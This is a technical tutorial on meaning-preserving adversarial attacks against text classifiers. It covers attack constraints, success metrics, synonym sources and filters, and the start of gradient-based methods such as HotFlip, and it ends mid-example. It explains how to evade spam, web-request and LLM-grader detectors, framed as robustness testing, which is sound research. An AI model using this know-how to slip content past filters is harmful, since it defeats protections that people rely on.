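# Testing text classifiers with adversarial examples that preserve meaning and grammar

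## What a meaning-preserving attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. A meaning-preserving attack rewords a text slightly, so that a human reader would still put it in the same category and find nothing wrong with the grammar, but the classifier assigns it to a different one. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labelled the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When "film" was changed to "films", the classifier labelled the review positive, though a human reader would still see it as negative. (These labels follow the paper's figure; the caption reverses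 them.)

Spammers can use such rewordings to get past filters, and attacks on text classifiers are older than the current generation of models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions work from 2004 on fooling the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. It calls this family of attacks evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model but not the model itself. The classifier under attack is the victim model, and an adversarial example is an altered text that it gets wrong after getting the original right. Developers can run the same attacks on their own classifiers to find out how much the answers depend on exact wording.

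### Why text has no invisible changes

A text classifier computes a confidence score for each category and assigns the label with the highest score. An edit to the text can change these scores a lot without changing the label. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked a model that sorted short encyclopaedic descriptions into 14 classes, including Company, Building and Film. When they deleted the word "British" from a description of a television series, the model's confidence in Film fell from 95.5% to 60.5%, but the label stayed the same. An attacker who could see the confidence scores would know to keep that deletion and try a second edit, but one who could see only the label would not know that the deletion had any effect.

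The model needs its input as numbers too. Many classifiers use word embeddings, which assign each word in the vocabulary a vector, that is, a fixed list of numbers (300 of them in one of the models that Liang and colleagues attacked). Training on large amounts of text gives words with similar uses similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

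$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$, the dot product is 24 and the product of the lengths is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96. The same formula works for whole sentences once a model called a sentence encoder has turned each one into a single vector.

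A gradient is also a list of numbers, one for each number in the input, giving the rate at which the model's error changes as that input number increases. For images, this is nearly all an attacker needs. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This raises the error, but $\varepsilon$ is so small that a person sees the same picture.

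Text has no counterpart to making a pixel slightly brighter, because there is no word between "film" and "films". Liang and colleagues tried the image method on text anyway. Their model represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 (in third place for the letter "c"). A small change to such a row gives one that matches no character, so the method has to substitute a different character. When they tried this on a description of a Suzuki motorcycle, the predicted class changed from Means of Transportation to Company, but the text now contained strings like "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still produced "matorcyclebmaaufacturea".

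The textbook definition of an adversarial example is hard to apply to text. It asks for the altered input $x'$ that is as close as possible to the original $x$ but gets a different label. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, points out that it is unclear how to measure closeness between texts, and that even with a measure, an attacker cannot minimise the distance by following gradients, because the input is discrete. A second survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), adds two differences between text and images. First, people notice altered text, and spelling or grammar checkers can catch some of it before it reaches the model. Second, a small edit such as deleting the word "not" can change what a text means, whereas changing a single pixel does not turn a cat into another animal.

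### The definition and its four kinds of constraint

Since an attacker cannot make the change invisible, the definition has to state what the change must leave intact. Morris and colleagues do this with a goal and a list of constraints. Let $F$ be the victim model and $x$ a text that it labels correctly. An altered text $x_{adv}$ succeeds if

$$G(F, x_{adv}) \ \text{is true, and}\ C_i(x, x_{adv})\ \text{is true for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

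$G$ tests whether the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Each $C_i$ is a yes-or-no check on the pair of texts, and the edit must pass all of them. The model must also label $x$ correctly at the start, because otherwise a changed answer might be a correction.

An earlier definition is a special case of this one. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms and that later papers use as a standard comparison. Their definition requires that the prediction change and that a similarity score between the original and altered texts stay above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which amounts to a single constraint on meaning and grammar together. Morris and colleagues separate four kinds of constraint and illustrate each by damaging the same line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

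| Constraint | What the edit must preserve | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What the text conveys | "…to a winter's day?" |
| Grammar | Grammatical correctness | "Shall I compares thee…" |
| Overlap | Most of the original characters | "…conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The look of an unaltered text | "Am I gonna compare thee…" |

Overlap is the easiest of these to compute. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It is a poor guide to the other constraints. Changing "compare" to "compares" takes one edit and ruins the grammar, while changing "film" to "films" in the soundtrack review also takes one edit but does almost no harm. Changing "summer" to "winter" takes four edits and ruins the meaning. The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure.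 "Gonna" keeps the meaning and is acceptable informal English, but Shakespeare never used it, and a reader who knows the sonnet would suspect tampering.

The attacker's goal determines how many of the four an attack has to satisfy. A student who reworks a plagiarised essay to get past a detector needs correct grammar, because a teacher will also read it. People who download an illegally copied document may know that someone has altered it and not mind, as long as it still means the same thing. Liang and colleagues similarly point out that an altered spam message has to get through the filter and still sell the product.

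Preserving meaning is the most important requirement, because it usually guarantees that the original label is still correct. Relabeling thousands of altered texts by hand would be laborious, so an attack reuses the original labels, which is safe only if the edits leave the relevant content unchanged. TextFooler once changed a review that called a film "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic" into one that called it "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy". This counted as a success because BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, but the new prediction was arguably correct for the altered review.

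A change that preserves meaning can still change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Any task that concerns style, period or authorship has this problem. A change can also alter the meaning but keep the label. Replacing the composer's name in the soundtrack review makes it recommend a different record, but it is still a negative review of the film. People therefore have to judge label, meaning and grammar separately, and an adversarial example is valid only if it passes on all three.

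The constraints inside a running attack are automatic substitutes for those judges. A similarity score of 0.9 means that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which is evidence that the texts have similar meanings but far from proof. For example, *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests. One attack produced altered requests with average similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on the two datasets, but the paper warns that such scores cannot guarantee that a request is still valid or still does what its sender intended. The gap between similarity scores and preserved meaning is less stark for ordinary prose, but human ratings of well-known attacks show that it is still large.

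### What the attacker wants, changes and knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose in advance. In the notation above, $G$ is true for an untargeted attack when $F(x_{adv})$ differs from the correct label, and for a targeted attack only when it equals the chosen label. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels, but the targeted one is much harder when there are 14, as in an attack by Liang and colleagues. They inserted the word "historic" into a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange, which changed the classifier's label from Company, at 99.7% confidence, to Building, at 88.6%.

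An attacker can edit characters, words, or whole phrases and sentences. In a character-level edit, Liang and colleagues replaced "film" with the misspelling "flim", which changed the classifier's label from Film to Company. Word-level edits replace, insert or remove words, and synonym replacement is the most common form. Larger edits add or rephrase whole phrases and sentences, and some of these preserve meaning only loosely. To get a text about a light aircraft classified as Film, Liang and colleagues added an invented sentence about the aircraft appearing in an American romantic movie. They argued that the addition leaves the main content unchanged. That is true of the rest of the text, but the added sentence leads readers to believe something false about the aircraft.

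*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) divides attacks differently, into those that keep a text looking similar, chiefly through typos, and those that keep its meaning and syntax. This report covers only the second group. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect adversarial texts, gives practical reasons to focus on words: spell-checkers filter out many character edits, and sentence rewriting has had low success rates and poor similarity to the original. The works it cites for the second claim date from 2019 and 2021, so that claim may not hold for rewriting with newer language models.

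How an attack searches for its edits depends on how much the attacker can see of the victim model.

| Access | What the attacker can obtain | Term in the NIST catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The model's internals, and so the gradient for any text | White-box |
| Scores | The confidence in each label, for every text submitted | Black-box, score-based |
| Label only | The predicted label, for every text submitted | Black-box, decision-based |
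| None | No answers from the victim model while building the attack | Transfer from a substitute model |

In NIST's terminology, Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and use "gray-box" for one who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Papers on text attacks usually call an attack white-box if the attacker can compute gradients. This looser sense is more useful for text because access to gradients, rather than to training data, changes how the search works. NIST's term "decision-based" means label-only, which much of the text literature, including *PivotAttack* (2026), calls "hard-label".

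In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against their own surrogate model and then tries them on the victim. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. The attacker can train a surrogate to copy the victim's answers, which requires querying the victim first, or train several surrogates without querying it. *SEP-Attack* (2026) counts only a few transfer methods for text, all of which take the second approach.

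The 2025 catalogue is NIST's latest final edition. NIST released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December, and NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The 2025 terms are still the ones to use for attacks on classifiers.

### Test sets and measures

Four collections of English texts turn up in most of this work. The sizes and lengths below are those that Jin and colleagues give.

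| Test set | Task | Training texts | Test texts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 |

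The Yelp labels come from star ratings, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive. Attacks are slow, so researchers seldom run them on a full test set; Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 texts at random from each. The choice of test set has a large effect on the success rate, so a rate means very little unless the test set is named. Against the same victim model, *PivotAttack* reports success on 51.5% of MR texts and 12.9% of Yelp texts.

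After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim model still labels correctly once the attack has run. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. If $A_0$ is the accuracy before the attack and $A_1$ the accuracy after it,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}.$$

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT got 909 right before the attack and 136 after it, so the attack flipped 773. Its success rate is 773 divided by 909, or 85.0%, the same figure that Morris and colleagues list for this attack. This rate is easy to confuse with the fall in accuracy, which is 77.3 percentage points, or with the share of reviews that BERT gets wrong after the attack, which is 86.4% and includes the 91 it already got wrong.

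Papers do not always state which texts they include when calculating an attack's success rate. *PivotAttack* defines the rate as the proportion of "successfully misclassified examples", so a reader has to check whether the total includes texts the model misclassified before the attack. If it does, a weak classifier will look easier to attack than it is.

The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the length of the text. Changing "film" to "films" in a ten-word text gives a share of 10%. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on MR and 6.1% on IMDB, but IMDB texts are longer, so in a text of average length it changed about three words on MR and about thirteen on IMDB. Papers usually also report a similarity score from a sentence encoder, because a harmless plural and a swap of "summer" for "winter" each count as one changed word.

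The query count is the average number of times an attack queries the victim model for one text. TextFooler needed 166 queries on MR and 1,134 on IMDB, because IMDB's texts are longer and have more words to try. The query budget is the limit a tester sets in advance. The choice of budget and level of access depends on who might plausibly attack the classifier. Query counts are comparable only between attacks with the same access. *WADBERT* makes this point about an attack that also uses gradients, which provide information that the query count doesn't reflect. The count can also leave out preparation. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains its attacking program in advance on offline models that need little compute, and its reported figure includes only the queries sent to the target during the attack.

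## Finding replacement words that keep meaning and grammar

A word-replacement attack collects candidates for each word of the text, filters them, and then searches the remaining candidates for a combination that fools the victim model. An item from AG News shows how much depends on the collecting and filtering. TextFooler changed the words "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" in its headline to "Second Privy Remit Sets Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". BERT misclassified the item, and the attack counted as a success. In the sentence under the headline, the same attack replaced "team" with "squad", which any reader would accept.

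*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) includes this example in an audit of where such attacks get their words and how well the filters work. Following "team" through every source and filter shows how "remit" got into the example.

### Synonym sets and sememes

WordNet is a database that sorts English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. It lists two senses of the noun "team". The first, a group of people working together, has the synonym "squad", which is a good replacement. WordNet supplies no other usable candidate, because the second sense, a team of animals harnessed to a load, has no synonym and the verb has only "team up".

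Many words have more senses than "team", and attacks usually pool the synonyms of all of them. Chiang and Lee use the film review "I highly recommend it" as an example. When "recommend" means expressing a good opinion, its synonym is "commend". When it means pushing for something, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate", but "I highly urge it" changes the reviewer's meaning. PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of the word is meant, changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos". It also replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a text about a scientist analysing a politician's blood.

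WordNet also offers few substitutes. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, counted between three and four per word on average, and none for "pie". Attacks still use WordNet. For example, *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) takes the closest WordNet synonyms, though one of its sample replacements changes only the capitalization, from "Average" to "average".

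Zang and colleagues used HowNet, a database that describes each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. In their attack, one word can replace another if they share a part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. The program reduces each word to its dictionary form before the lookup and restores the ending afterwards, so that a plural replaces a plural.

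This produced 11 to 14 substitutes per word. In a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish, "pie" had 63, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese" and "popcorn". Zang and colleagues consider many of them appropriate. They probably are for judging sentiment, but replacing "pie" with "cheese" changes which dish she breaks. Shared sememes seem to show only that two words name the same kind of thing. Substitutes for "team" would probably be other organised groups of people, such as "crew" or "club". The wider choice helps the attacker. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the same simple search fooled BERT on 74.8% of texts with HowNet candidates and 64.6% with WordNet candidates.

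Replacing one word at a time can break fixed phrases, whichever dictionary an attack uses. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of "tall school" for "high school" and "Fresh York" for "New York". The paper's attack first looks up each word and the one after it as a pair, or bigram, in WordNet. If the pair has synonyms, such as "secondary school" for "high school", the attack uses those and skips the single words. Otherwise it combines the WordNet and HowNet candidates for the single word. For a name, it also adds another name of the same type that is common in texts with other labels. Swapping names changes the facts, so it usually doesn't preserve meaning.

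### Counter-fitted word vectors

Opposites occur in similar contexts, so ordinary word vectors place them close together. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this with lists of known antonym pairs $A$ and synonym pairs $S$. They define distance as $d(u,w) = 1 - \cos(u,w)$ and adjust the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

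$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max(0,\, 1 - d'(u,w)) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d'(u,w) \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \max(0,\, d'(i,j) - d(i,j))$$

Here $d'$ is the distance after the adjustment. The first penalty pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" have a cosine of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The second pulls synonyms together. The third keeps every word close to its original neighbours $N(i)$, so that the vectors retain the information gained from ordinary text.

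The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the adjustment took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" is a verb, while "expensive" is an adjective. The neighbours of "British" now included "London" and "BBC", which are related to "British" but don't mean the same thing.

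The list for "team" has the same fault. Its 30 nearest neighbours include "squad" and "group", but also "chore", "computer", "appliance" and "remit". "Computer" and "appliance" probably come from the Paraphrase Database, which supplied the synonym pairs. It matches English words that share a translation, and Spanish *equipo* means both "team" and "equipment".

### Masked language models

A masked language model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words from their context, so an attack can hide a word and take the model's top predictions as candidate replacements. With "team" hidden in the headline, BERT's top 30 predictions include "company", "project", "rocket", "pilot" and "charity". The predictions fit the gap more or less well, but hardly any of them mean "team". Opposites can also fit the same gap. Yang and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" are equally fluent at the end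 of "the food was".

*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) leaves the word in place while BERT makes its predictions. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the model has no reason to prefer it to "dog", but a visible "cat" pulls the predictions towards its own meaning. With "team" visible, the list contains "crew", "committee" and "club", though also "weekend", "ballot" and "button". Because BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, the attack also removes antonyms with a dictionary. (Chiang and Lee list BERT-ATTACK among the attacks that hide the word, contrary to its own description.)

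| Source | Some candidates for "team" |
|---|---|
| WordNet | squad |
| HowNet (expected) | crew, club |
| Counter-fitted vectors | squad, group, teams, remit, chore, computer |
| BERT, word hidden | company, group, project, rocket, pilot |
| BERT, word visible | crew, firm, club, teams, weekend, of |

In 2023, Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, tried to repair the model itself. They had seen BERT-ATTACK replace "top" with "bottom", and BAE, another BERT-based attack, turn a line about an actor's "performances" into one about "finances". For each training sentence they made two variants, one with synonyms and close relatives of some words and one with antonyms of the same words. They then trained BERT to reduce

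$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j \left(e^{\cos(h,\,h_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

where $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the vectors of the original, the synonym variant and the antonym variant, and $j$ runs over the sentences processed together. The loss falls as the original moves towards its synonym variant and away from the antonyms. With $\tau = 0.05$, a difference of 0.1 in cosine becomes a factor of about 7.4, so the training reacts to small differences. To keep candidates within the subject, they also trained BERT to fill gaps in related texts, such as IMDB reviews for an attack on MR.

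The two kinds of training conflict when an attack also has to succeed. Plain BERT candidates fooled a BERT classifier on 56.4% of MR texts, with a semantic score of 0.654. Training on both aims at once raised the success rate to 60.6% and the semantic score to 0.848. Alternating between them gave a higher success rate, 65.4%, but a lower semantic score, 0.792, because the candidates were more varied. For "performances", they now included "actors", "scenes" and "director", which suit a film review but do not mean "performances". One sample output also has a grammatical error, "the script are immaculate".

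### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet as the standard to check how many candidates are real synonyms. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and collected 30 candidates for each from three sources. The table gives the average number of each type.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
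| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

More than 99% of the candidates from each source are invalid if only a synonym in the right sense counts as valid. Chiang and Lee reject other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", because most of them break the grammar.

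The WordNet count instead covers the 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in 4,140 successful attacks on BERT. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in another sense. (An appendix gives 16% and 73% for the same attack.) By this count, roughly four in five WordNet replacements are invalid.

These figures are probably too harsh. An automatic tool decided which sense each word had, and such tools make mistakes. WordNet also does not list "crew" as a synonym of "team", so this sensible replacement falls under "anything else", a group Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate. Zang and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of altered SST-2 sentences. For a WordNet attack on BERT, 66.5% of the successful examples kept their original label, compared with 90% agreement on unaltered sentences. A wrong-sense synonym can spoil the meaning of a sentence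 while leaving it clear that the reviewer liked the film.

### What the filters remove

The simplest filter compares parts of speech. It removes "of" from the list for "team" but keeps "weekend", "computer" and "remit", which are all nouns. Whether it removes "teams" depends on whether the tagger distinguishes singular from plural. TextFooler's filter is looser than most, since it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator* (Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) tags the substitute after putting it into the sentence, which matters for words like "sets" that can be a noun or a verb. If only the number is wrong, the method corrects the number and keeps the candidate.

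A word-vector threshold then rejects any new word whose vector has less than a minimum cosine similarity to the old word's vector. Chiang and Lee used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well this separates synonyms that have the right sense from other kinds of word. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right, and recall is the share of right words that the filter accepts. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5.

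| Right-sense synonyms against | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter works well on antonyms because counter-fitting moved them away from the original word, and on random words because they were never close. It barely helps with words that match the wrong sense of the original. Raising the threshold favours other forms of the same word, which tend to be closer than true synonyms. The test also leaves out the hardest cases, near neighbours like "remit". TextFooler gets its candidates from the same vectors it uses for the threshold, so every candidate already has a fairly high score. For "team", "remit" is among the 30 nearest neighbours and "crew" is not, so no threshold can keep "crew" and drop "remit".

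Loosening the threshold produces more adversarial examples, but they may not be valid. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the limits of an attack that combined word vectors with a language model, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of examples that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 49 label-preserving successes per 100 texts before the change and 47 after. Against an older recurrent network, the same calculation gives a rise from 44 to 54, so looser limits can also produce more label-preserving examples.

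Most attacks also use a sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the original and edited texts, and reject an edit if the cosine similarity is too low. Many compare only a window of seven words on either side of the replacement. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per item, using one type of replacement at a time, such as synonyms or antonyms, and measured the similarity each time. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about as high as synonyms for the right sense. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more. Two encoders trained on sentence similarity were better at distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, but could not reliably distinguish the right sense from the wrong one. Comparing whole items instead of windows raised the scores further.

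The thresholds differ a lot between attacks, as Chiang and Lee's overview shows.

| Attack | Minimum word-vector cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Other filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | None | None |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | Part of speech |
| BERT-ATTACK | None | At most 0.7, by data set | None listed |
| BAE | None | 0.936 | None listed |
| TextFooler-Adj | 0.9 | 0.98 | Part of speech, grammar checker |

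BAE compares each text with the version one replacement earlier, so ten small changes can add up to a large one even though its threshold looks strict. TextFooler-Adj is a later version of TextFooler with thresholds tuned to human judgements.

Rafiei Asl and colleagues argue that a single threshold suits some words and not others. They set one for each word from the scores of its own candidates, for instance

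$$T = S_N - \lambda\,(S_{max} - S_N)$$

where $S_{max}$ is the best score and $S_N$ the $N$th best. If these are 0.98 and 0.90 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.86. They never let it fall below 0.7. The method adapts to the spread of the scores but inherits their blind spots. One of its published successes changes "Great location!" to "Terrible location!", which reverses the first statement of a positive Yelp review.

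That example also passed a language-model filter. Rafiei Asl and colleagues use GPT-2, which estimates how likely a word is given the words before it, and score a candidate by its probability minus that of the original word. "Terrible" is a likely first word for a review. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic attack from 2018 that also uses a language model to exclude words that do not fit the context. This kind of filter would probably catch "Second Private Remit", but it would score "company" above "squad". A word that fits the context better can be further from the original meaning. In the instructions to human raters in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), "save" is a more natural-sounding replacement for "destroy" than "knock" is, but it changes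 the meaning entirely.

The last filter is a grammar checker. TextFooler-Adj rejects a text if LanguageTool, an open-source checker, finds new errors in it. To test LanguageTool, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. It then found an average of 0.97 errors per item, and none in a headline that now began "IBM to hires even more new workers". "Second Private Remit Sets Launch Date" makes no sense, but it contains no grammatical error for LanguageTool to find.

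The next table applies all the filters to possible replacements for "team". "Squad" and "remit" appear as replacements in TextFooler's output, so both can pass its own three filters. The other results follow from how the filters work.

| Candidate | Filter likely to remove it |
|---|---|
| squad | None |
| crew | A strict word-vector threshold |
| remit | Language-model probability |
| teams | Part of speech, if the tags mark number; perhaps the grammar checker |
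| weekend | Word-vector threshold |
| of | Part of speech |

Chiang and Lee's counts let us check the filters as a group by comparing the candidates for the replaced words with the replacements used in successful attacks on BERT.

| Type of word | 30 nearest neighbours | TextFooler's replacements | TextFooler-Adj's replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
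| Synonym in another sense | 3.4% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Another form of the same word | 5.2% | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Anything else | 90.7% | 90.9% | 42.9% |

TextFooler's filters barely changed the mixture. The search may have offset some of their effect by choosing whichever words fooled BERT, but there is no sign that the filters favoured synonyms. The stricter version raised the share of synonyms, mostly by producing far fewer successful attacks, but it mainly filled the texts with other forms of the original words, such as "Recall Voted" for "Recall Vote" in one headline.

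### Language models as thesaurus and as judge

A large language model can also supply replacement words, since it can read the whole sentence and follow an instruction to keep its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGLM-Pro a sentence and one of its words and asked for synonyms that would preserve meaning and grammar, ranked by similarity. They used 15 synonyms per word, protected names and pronouns from replacement, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. For a fair comparison, they ran TextFooler and BAE with the same filters, and two people judged the results.

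| Attack on BERT | Success on MR, original filters | Success on MR, shared filters | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 89.8% | 31.4% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 59.2% | 16.2% | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| ChatGLM-Pro synonyms | – | 25.5% | 89.1% | 13.0% |

The readers gave unaltered texts the original label 90.2% of the time, so the language model's synonyms barely changed how they labeled the texts. TextFooler still found more adversarial examples under the shared filters, but readers thought more than half of them looked computer-altered. Some of the model's synonyms are also flawed. In a review containing the phrase "rewarded with some fine acting", it replaced "rewarded" with "advantaged". Both readers preferred this to TextFooler's "recompense" and to BAE's version, which changed "fine" to "bad".

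Later work has applied the idea to other targets. *FDLLM* (2025) tests a detector that identifies which model generated a text. It replaces only a few rare content words, asking an outside language model for synonyms that suit the context. A baseline in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) also lets the model choose which words to replace. It asks for a version of the text that uses synonyms and keeps the meaning, tests the result, and repeats up to twenty times.

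The older sources remain in use. *Breaking BERT* (2025) takes synonyms from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, keeps those with the right part of speech and then applies a sentence encoder. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) uses BERT's ranked predictions, but checks similarity as it moves through the text, not just at the end, and switches to another candidate when the score falls too low. *SEP-Attack* replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, using synonym sets. *RL-ATTACK* criticizes these generators as external rules that are not tuned to the weaknesses of a particular victim model. That is a drawback for an attacker, but a fixed list of candidates helps a tester compare several classifiers.

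Language models can also do the filtering. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which attacks language models that grade answers, GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Turning text into bullet points scored 1.000, changes of sentiment 0.887 and appeals to authority 0.717. Unlike cosine similarity, such a rating can change when an edit reverses a statement, and the model can judge label, meaning and grammar separately. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and their two readers preferred the language model's examples for grammar and meaning. If the same model proposes the synonyms and judges them, it may approve its own mistakes, so the judge should be a different model and a person should check a sample of its verdicts.

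### Choosing a source and its filters

For a new test in which valid examples matter more than a high success rate, the best of these sources is a large language model that sees the whole sentence. It requires one request to the language model per word, and the query count does not include these requests. The tester should save the candidate lists, because a later version of the model may give different ones.

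WordNet is the better choice when the test must use few resources and be exactly repeatable. The tester should identify the sense of each word first, as Chiang and Lee recommend, look up bigrams before single words, and accept that some words will have no candidates. HowNet can supply candidates for those words when the label depends only on broad content, such as a news item's topic. It is a poor choice when the label depends on exact facts, because it may replace "pie" with "pizza".

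Counter-fitted vectors are mainly useful for comparison with the many published attacks that rely on them. Masked language models give fluent candidates, but these need a separate check for antonyms, especially in sentiment tests. Switching between the two methods does not necessarily change the success rate much. In *HQA-Attack* (2024), BERT candidates performed about as well as counter-fitted ones within the same attack.

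Whatever the source of the replacement words, the fastest filters should come first. Checking part of speech and looking up antonyms in a dictionary removes clear errors with almost no computation, and giving each replacement the original word's ending prevents many of the mistakes that LanguageTool misses. A sentence-encoder threshold can then discard texts whose meaning is far from the original. A language-model judge is slow, so it makes sense to use it only on the texts that fool the victim model.

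## White-box attacks that follow the model's gradients

Once an attack has a list of candidates for each word, it has to find a combination that fools the victim model. A text with $N$ words and $M$ candidates per word has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, as Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. For a 20-word film review with ten candidates per word, that is about $7 \times 10^{20}$ versions, far too many to test. A white-box attack uses the gradient to choose which ones to try. It runs the text through the model once to get a prediction (a forward pass), then works back from the error to the gradient at every input vector (a backward pass). These two passes give information about every position at once.

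### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip, the attack that most later gradient methods build on, estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the model's error, or loss. Let $e$ be the vector of the current word, $e'$ the vector of a candidate and $L$ the loss. Imagine sliding from $e$ to $e'$ along a straight line. At the start of the line, the loss changes at the rate $(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L(e)$. If that rate stayed the same all the way, the total change would be

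$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L(e).$$

This is a first-order estimate, since it uses the slope of the loss but ignores its curvature. After one forward and one backward pass, scoring each candidate takes only a dot product. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the estimate is the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the old one.

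An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the estimate works and how it can fail. Suppose the current word is at $(1,1)$ and the loss around it is

$$L(x,y) = 0.4 + 0.2(x-1) - 0.1(x-1)^2 + 0.1(y-1).$$

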